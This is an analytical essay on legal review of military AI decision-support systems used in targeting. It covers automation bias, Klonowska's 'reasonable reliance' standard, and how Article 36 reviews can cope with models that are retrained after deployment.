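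Klonowska finds that AI systems can constrain deliberation instead of supporting it. Suggestions arrive quickly, and some concern people or vehicles that will soon move, so ignoring one begins to feel like a risk. The analyst often can't trace why the software made a suggestion, and so has little basis for challenging it. Trust in the software makes a challenge even less likely. In the Asser Institute interview, Klonowska says that states are running "trust calibration" projects to keep users from rejecting the systems, and that a state which buys AI for speed is unlikely to add procedures that slow it down. The thesis also discusses legal disincentives to reject AI outputs. These might arise because an officer who follows the software and turns out to be wrong can plead an honest mistake, while one who overrules it and loses soldiers as a result would find the decision harder to defend.

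Experts disagreed sharply about how AI systems shape their users' decisions after the first reports on Lavender and Gospel. In a June 2024 Lieber Institute post, Klonowska sorts their responses into two groups. The first group asked whether the people involved had met their duties. Mimran had pointed out that commanders may disregard a recommendation, but he admitted elsewhere that they are more likely to accept one under pressure. Legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argued that nobody can take the required precautions without time to look into a target, whether or not AI is involved. The second group asked whether the technology's speed, biases and errors make unlawful decisions more likely. For example, a small mistake in one program can skew a second program that uses its output, and then a third.

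Klonowska wants more work of the second kind, and she criticises nearly everyone for leaving out the engineers. Her survey can't settle the dispute about Gaza, because those arguing relied on contested reports and mostly didn't know how long people spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) later studied Israel's reported use of these systems in more detail in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that the systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The paper supports Klonowska's general point but is hardly independent confirmation, because it draws on the same disputed events and Bo works at the Asser Institute.

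### Reasonable reliance

As a remedy, Klonowska proposes a standard she calls reasonable reliance. Under this standard, commanders should actively question whether relying on an AI system is reasonable in the situation at hand, even if the system usually works. They should also manage the system's uncertainties as part of their job.

A commander might reasonably use the 288 flags on the road near the front to decide where to send a drone for a closer look. But about two in three flags are wrong, so a flag would not be sufficient proof for a strike. If the commander then learns that most enemy units have left, the same flags deserve even less trust, although the screen has not changed.

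The standard's main attraction is that it puts responsibility on someone who can act on it. But it is hard to reconcile with Klonowska's other findings. If users have too little time and can't see how the software works, telling them to question it harder won't achieve much. Klonowska seems to recognise this, because the thesis includes a table of measures that shape reasonable reliance. The commander on the road needs to know how often flags are correct there, and somebody has to measure that beforehand because a subordinate can't work it out during an attack.

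### The case that AI improves precautions

Defenders of these systems can argue that people also make many targeting mistakes. Tired analysts misread images, and an army without software may check fewer things. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI should produce more false positives than people, and argues that the debate has focused too much on the human operator. He divides the process into stages, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular person, and looks for precautions at each one. An army could choose a slower method with fewer errors, pick better features, raise the threshold, or have an analyst check something the software did not consider.

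The law requires only feasible precautions, and on Wolf's account a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving a system's errors does far more good when two in ten of its suggestions are wrong than when one in a hundred is. So an army has to measure the system's error rate to know which precautions the law requires. This is a good argument, and it makes testing before deployment more important.

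Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, another DILEMA researcher, are wary of asking whether people or AI perform better. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), their chapter argues that AI changes how people carry out targeting, so it isn't simply a replacement that does the same job with fewer mistakes. They also think the usual measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations. In a statement to van Turennout for *AI in the battlefield* (2025), they warn that even a "well-performing AI-enabled system" can have unintended consequences because of how people interact with it.

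They are right that testing software alone against an analyst alone would reveal little about how the two work together in a war. But an army can compare its whole targeting process with and without the software, and Wolf's approach needs roughly that comparison. The comparison should count total harm as well as error rates. If an army wrongly attacks civilians in 10% of 50 strikes, it carries out five wrongful strikes. If software halves that rate but lets the army carry out 200 strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises to ten.

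AI's effects on proportionality assessments are also mixed. Klonowska thinks that AI analysis of an attack's indirect consequences, such as what happens to a hospital when a strike cuts its power, can expand what counts as reasonable to consider. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines the same reasonable-commander standard and emphasises human judgement. A major concern is that a number on a screen can anchor a commander's judgement. The United States used to set "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. These values were not meant to define what was lawful, but a commander who can accept ten deaths without higher approval may start to think of ten as acceptable. A software estimate could have the same effect. It might improve a commander's knowledge of the likely harm, but it cannot determine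 whether that harm is excessive.

### Questions for a reviewer

The thesis's table of contents lists no chapter on Article 36. The following questions are inferred from the thesis's findings and Wolf's argument, and Klonowska might choose others.

- Which features does the system use, who chose them, and which of them merely correlate with being a lawful target?
- How rare are real targets where the army plans to use the system, and what share of its flags will be right there?
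- What does the screen leave out? Testers could hide known targets that the software misses and see whether users find them anyway.
- Who sets the confidence threshold, and can the analyst see or change it?
- What happens to an error when another program uses the output?
- What will tell a commander that conditions have changed enough to stop relying on the system?
- How many wrong suggestions do users catch when they work at the planned speed?

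The last question is the most direct test of the claim that a person still decides. A reviewer could give analysts a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, with the staffing and time they would have in war, and give a second group the same material without the suggestions. If the first group did badly, the reviewer could approve the system on condition that each analyst handles fewer suggestions per hour, or that every strike needs a second source. Even if the analysts on the road near the front caught 80% of the wrong flags and never rejected a right one, which would be an excellent result, they would approve 130 vehicles, about 40 of them civilian.

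## Deciding when to review a system that keeps changing

Those figures would describe the software and the analysts on the day of the test. If engineers retrain the model a week later, the analysts may catch more or fewer of its mistakes, and nobody will know which until someone repeats the test.

Weapons reviewers rarely had this problem. According to Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, lawyers could assume that a rifle or missile in service was the same version they had assessed. Even weapons software used to be fairly stable. The American advocacy group ARI explains in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that older systems such as Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output.

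### Techno-legal tinkering

Klonowska's doctoral thesis treats military AI as permanently unfinished. Engineers keep modifying, retraining and fine-tuning the models, and this work also shifts legal norms. Klonowska calls this techno-legal tinkering.

The University of Amsterdam's summary traces the practice to the difficulty of matching training data to the battlefield. A model trained to recognise rocket launchers from summer photographs may have to find them in snow, under nets or next to unfamiliar farm machinery. In the Asser Institute interview, Cakmak's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched* (2025), Klonowska points out that adversaries also adopt new tactics, bring in new weapons and try to fool the software. AI systems can't always pick up such changes reliably, so people have to update them. Vasankari's Finnish doctoral dissertation, *War Machine Learning*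 (2026), also found data to be the main constraint on military AI.

Klonowska reports that software engineers deployed at the front already adjust AI systems when their performance fluctuates. If enemy crews start hiding launchers under hay, an engineer working beside the analysts can collect new footage and retrain the model within days, which an army has good reason to want. Klonowska accepts that tinkering is necessary, but she told the University of Amsterdam in March 2026 that updated systems "usually cannot be adequately tested" and that a small change to the code can have big consequences.

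One reason may be that a small test can miss a large rise in errors, while a larger test takes longer to prepare. Suppose a program used to wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles, and the unit tests an update on footage of 100 civilian vehicles. Even if the update has doubled the error rate to 4%, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the program will wrongly flag two or fewer and so look no worse than before. With 2,000 vehicles, the doubling would be obvious, at around 80 wrong flags instead of 40. But somebody has to find and label those vehicles, and by then the engineer may have produced another update.

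On the legal side, Klonowska argues that the promise of gradual improvement hides a system's current flaws. Officers who expect the next update to fix wrong flags may come to accept the current number of them as normal, and this can change what commanders consider reasonable when they decide on an attack.

Tinkering creates a serious problem for Klonowska's 2021 argument. If a state reviews a program before deployment and engineers then change it every week, the review soon no longer describes the program in use. The thesis summary doesn't mention Article 36, so this point is an inference from her findings. She may well make the same inference in "Elusive Adaptability in Military AI", a forthcoming article listed in the bibliography released by the University of Amsterdam. Its subtitle links Article 36 reviews to feedback loops in "offline learning systems", which learn only when engineers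 retrain them.

### What a review can establish at each stage

Article 36 requires a state to review a new item at four stages: study, development, acquisition and adoption. Buchan thinks the review can be fairly light at the study stage, should usually be more intensive during development, and can be shorter at adoption if the item has already passed an earlier review.

There may be no model to test during the study stage, but a lawyer can still say which uses would be unlawful, which personal characteristics should never mark someone as a target, and what records the system should keep. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software that a state is developing for its police. The duty to review it begins once the state decides the software would also be useful in war.

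The best time to change a system is during development, when engineers have prototypes and test results and a reviewer can still ask for different training data or a different screen. When the state acquires a finished product, it can check the supplier's claims against its own footage and negotiate what the supplier must disclose. The reviewer must wait until adoption to test the version that troops will use, with the staff who will operate it and on footage from the place where they will work. That test gives the best evidence of real performance, but changes are most expensive by then.

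Britain's Ministry of Defence conducts reviews at several points in traditional procurement, starting when it commits money to developing a capability, according to Sari and Evans's *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026). But companies increasingly develop military AI with private investment and offer it to the ministry nearly finished. If a late review finds a legal problem, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, accept restrictions that make the product less useful, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect calls to cut legal corners to grow stronger when the armed forces need the product more urgently.

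None of the four stages comes after a system has entered service. From then on, Article 36 requires another review only if a change makes the system "new".

### When a changed system becomes "new"

Buchan's answer is that an existing item becomes new when it undergoes a material change, which the state must judge case by case. If software that defends a state's own networks gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs, it needs another review. A drone that engineers make smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. (Buchan also requires a new review when the state's legal obligations change, even if the item stays the same.)

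Two of the sources Buchan cites for this test are broader than the test itself. In 2016 Britain promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. The ICRC's 2006 guide covers modifications that alter a weapon's function, but it separately lists weapons that passed a review and were "subsequently modified", a phrase that, read literally, would include almost every software update.

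In its April 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, Australia goes further and says it will review an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Buchan also cites Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders (2023) as supporters of continuous review. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Copeland divides the process into three stages. Lawyers first tell designers what the law requires. Before the weapon is used in armed conflict, they determine whether it is lawful, and during use they monitor whether it remains so.

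Australia's sentence and Copeland's stages are about autonomous weapons, but the technical reason for them also applies to decision-support systems. A retrained image-recognition model can get worse whether it is used to steer a drone or to inform an analyst. Several researchers have extended the argument to these systems. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough for models that later change, and they explicitly include decision support. Jonathan Kwik's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* also covers both kinds of system, and Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, argues for repeated reviews of AI used in targeting.

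The legal basis for repeated review is weaker for decision support, because a state that doesn't accept a duty to review advisory software once is unlikely to accept a duty to review it repeatedly. Sari and Evans, for instance, argue that software that only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, avoid this problem by relying on common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which is not limited to "new" weapons or to the time before use. This seems a better basis for reviewing changing software than stretching the word "new", although common Article 1 doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly a state should review it.

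The two answers can lead to different results for the same program. In this invented example, a program monitors the roads around a village and flags possible military vehicles. Analysts use the flags to decide where to send a drone for a closer look, and a reviewer has approved the program for that purpose. The table applies each answer to four later changes.

| Change | Review only after a material change | Review across the system's life |
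|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | Probably no review, since the model works as before | Short test of what analysts now notice and miss |
| Retraining on data from another region | Depends on how much the model's behaviour has changed | Repeat the accuracy tests in every area of use |
| Lower alert threshold | Unclear, since the function is the same but wrong flags increase | Measure the new workload and test the analysts again |
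| Move from surveillance to nominating targets | New review | New review |

Both answers require a new review when the program starts nominating targets. Something similar happened with Project Maven, which Assaad and Dorsey say began as a video-analysis tool before operators experimented with it and repurposed it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep". ABC 17 News reported that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has since demonstrated how the Maven Smart System identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. A change like this can happen without new code. If analysts start passing on the program's flags as suggested targets, a reviewer who tracks only software versions will miss the change.

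The main weakness of the material-change test appears when a model is retrained. The amount of new data doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has changed materially, so someone has to test it, and testing is already a large part of a review. The Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* discusses a related case in which an army captures an enemy's model and trains it further. The enemy's original review may be little help once the model has learned from entirely different data. It seems safest to presume that retraining on data from another region is material until tests show otherwise.

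Lowering the threshold changes only a number in the settings and leaves the model as it was. But suppose that on the road near the front, the program now finds 97 of the 100 military vehicles instead of 90, and wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles instead of 2%. The analysts then have 592 flags to check instead of 288, and only 16% of them are right. Under Buchan's test, a state could reasonably argue either way about whether the change is material.

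The clearest disagreement is over the screen layout, which Buchan would probably treat like the lighter drone. Klonowska's work on dashboards suggests more caution, because a layout that enlarges the flagged vehicles and shrinks the rest of the footage could stop analysts from spotting a launcher that the program missed.

Reviewing only after material changes saves time, but small changes can add up. Ten updates that each raise the rate of wrong flags by 0.3 percentage points would take it from 2% to 5%, even though no single update looked material.

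Lifelong review would catch this, but it requires monitoring, periodic re-testing and control of which version is in use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends all three for AI that changes after deployment. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force warns that current AI rules may unintentionally slow the adoption of fast-changing technology. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that the pace of innovation in Ukraine already strains American policy on weapons reviews, and Sari and Evans describe the British team that conducts the reviews as stretched. Delay can also harm civilians. If an update would stop the program from flagging hay barns, a unit waiting for approval keeps using the worse version.

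A reviewer could combine the two answers by approving a range of changes in advance. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, does something similar for civilian products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment. A military reviewer might let engineers retrain the program as long as it wrongly flags no more than 3% of civilian vehicles in a local test. Anything beyond that, or any new use, would require a full review. The limit should stay fixed across updates. This is probably the most workable answer, but it depends on the kind of testing that Klonowska says updated systems usually don't get.

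### Conditions for advisory software

A reviewer can also limit where and how troops use a system. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle that selects targets and fires on them with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in suitable conditions.

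A commander can see whether it is raining and how fast the vehicle is going. For advisory software, the important conditions are often invisible, such as what share of the vehicles on a road are military or how closely the area resembles the training data. The reviewer would have to turn them into instructions that a unit can follow. For the program that watches the roads, the conditions might be:

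- Use only the approved version, and only in the area where the army tested it.
- Treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, never as sufficient evidence for a strike.
- Give each analyst no more than 12 flags an hour. If more arrive, leave them unchecked and don't act on them.
- Each week, check a random sample of flags against other sources, and stop using the program if too few are right.
- Stop using it after a major enemy withdrawal or a change in camouflage until someone has tested it again.
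- Renew the approval after three months.

As further safeguards, Davit Khachatryan suggests that systems fall back to a cautious mode, such as surveillance only, when circumstances are uncertain, and that they keep tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. These records would let a reviewer check whether the unit had followed the conditions.

Buchan's conditions for Where's Daddy?, the Israeli program that tracks people to their homes, are less specific. Buchan says the review should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before any attack, and remind them to consider waiting or using a less destructive weapon. These conditions are sensible, but they mostly repeat what the law already requires of commanders. A limit of 12 flags an hour adds more because an inspector can tell whether a unit has broken it.

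### Software bought from companies

A state that buys a system must review it itself rather than rely on the judgement of the seller or another state. Britain says it reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. Buchan gives two good reasons for this rule. The seller's claims about accuracy or legality may turn out to be wrong, and the buyer may combine the product with other equipment in a way the seller never considered.

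A state that buys an AI system may not be able to examine it properly. Goussac and Liivoja point out that companies hold much of the necessary information and expertise. Trade secrets, worries about liability, classification and a shortage of technical experts among reviewers can limit what a state learns. Companies also increasingly deliver military AI as a service and update it while it is in use. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company might change it without any action by the armed forces.

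When Klonowska spoke to the University of Amsterdam in March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the use of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in targeting operations. For Klonowska, the dispute shows how much companies can influence military practice through the design of their technology. She says it also revealed that AI companies were unclear about how their systems would be used and what guardrails the government was imposing.

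That lack of clarity would hamper a review, because the army needs information from the company to predict how a model will behave, and the company can't test the model for a use it doesn't know about. An Article 36 review wouldn't resolve such a dispute, even in a state that the article binds, because it determines whether a use would be lawful, and a company may object to a lawful use.

A buyer has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make demonstrated legal compliance a condition of purchase. For software that keeps changing, the contract should probably also require notice of every update, access for the state's testers, and the right to keep the old version until they finish testing the new one. A small country buying a popular product may struggle to get these terms.

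Neither British nor American rules ensure that advisory software gets a legal review. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, according to Sari and Evans, and instructs companies to obtain their own legal advice. When their article appeared in June 2026, the ministry had not yet published the legal section of the accompanying handbook. Sari and Evans also warn that privately developed decision-support software may fall outside Article 36 reviews. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so it excludes advisory programs that the Defense Department buys separately.
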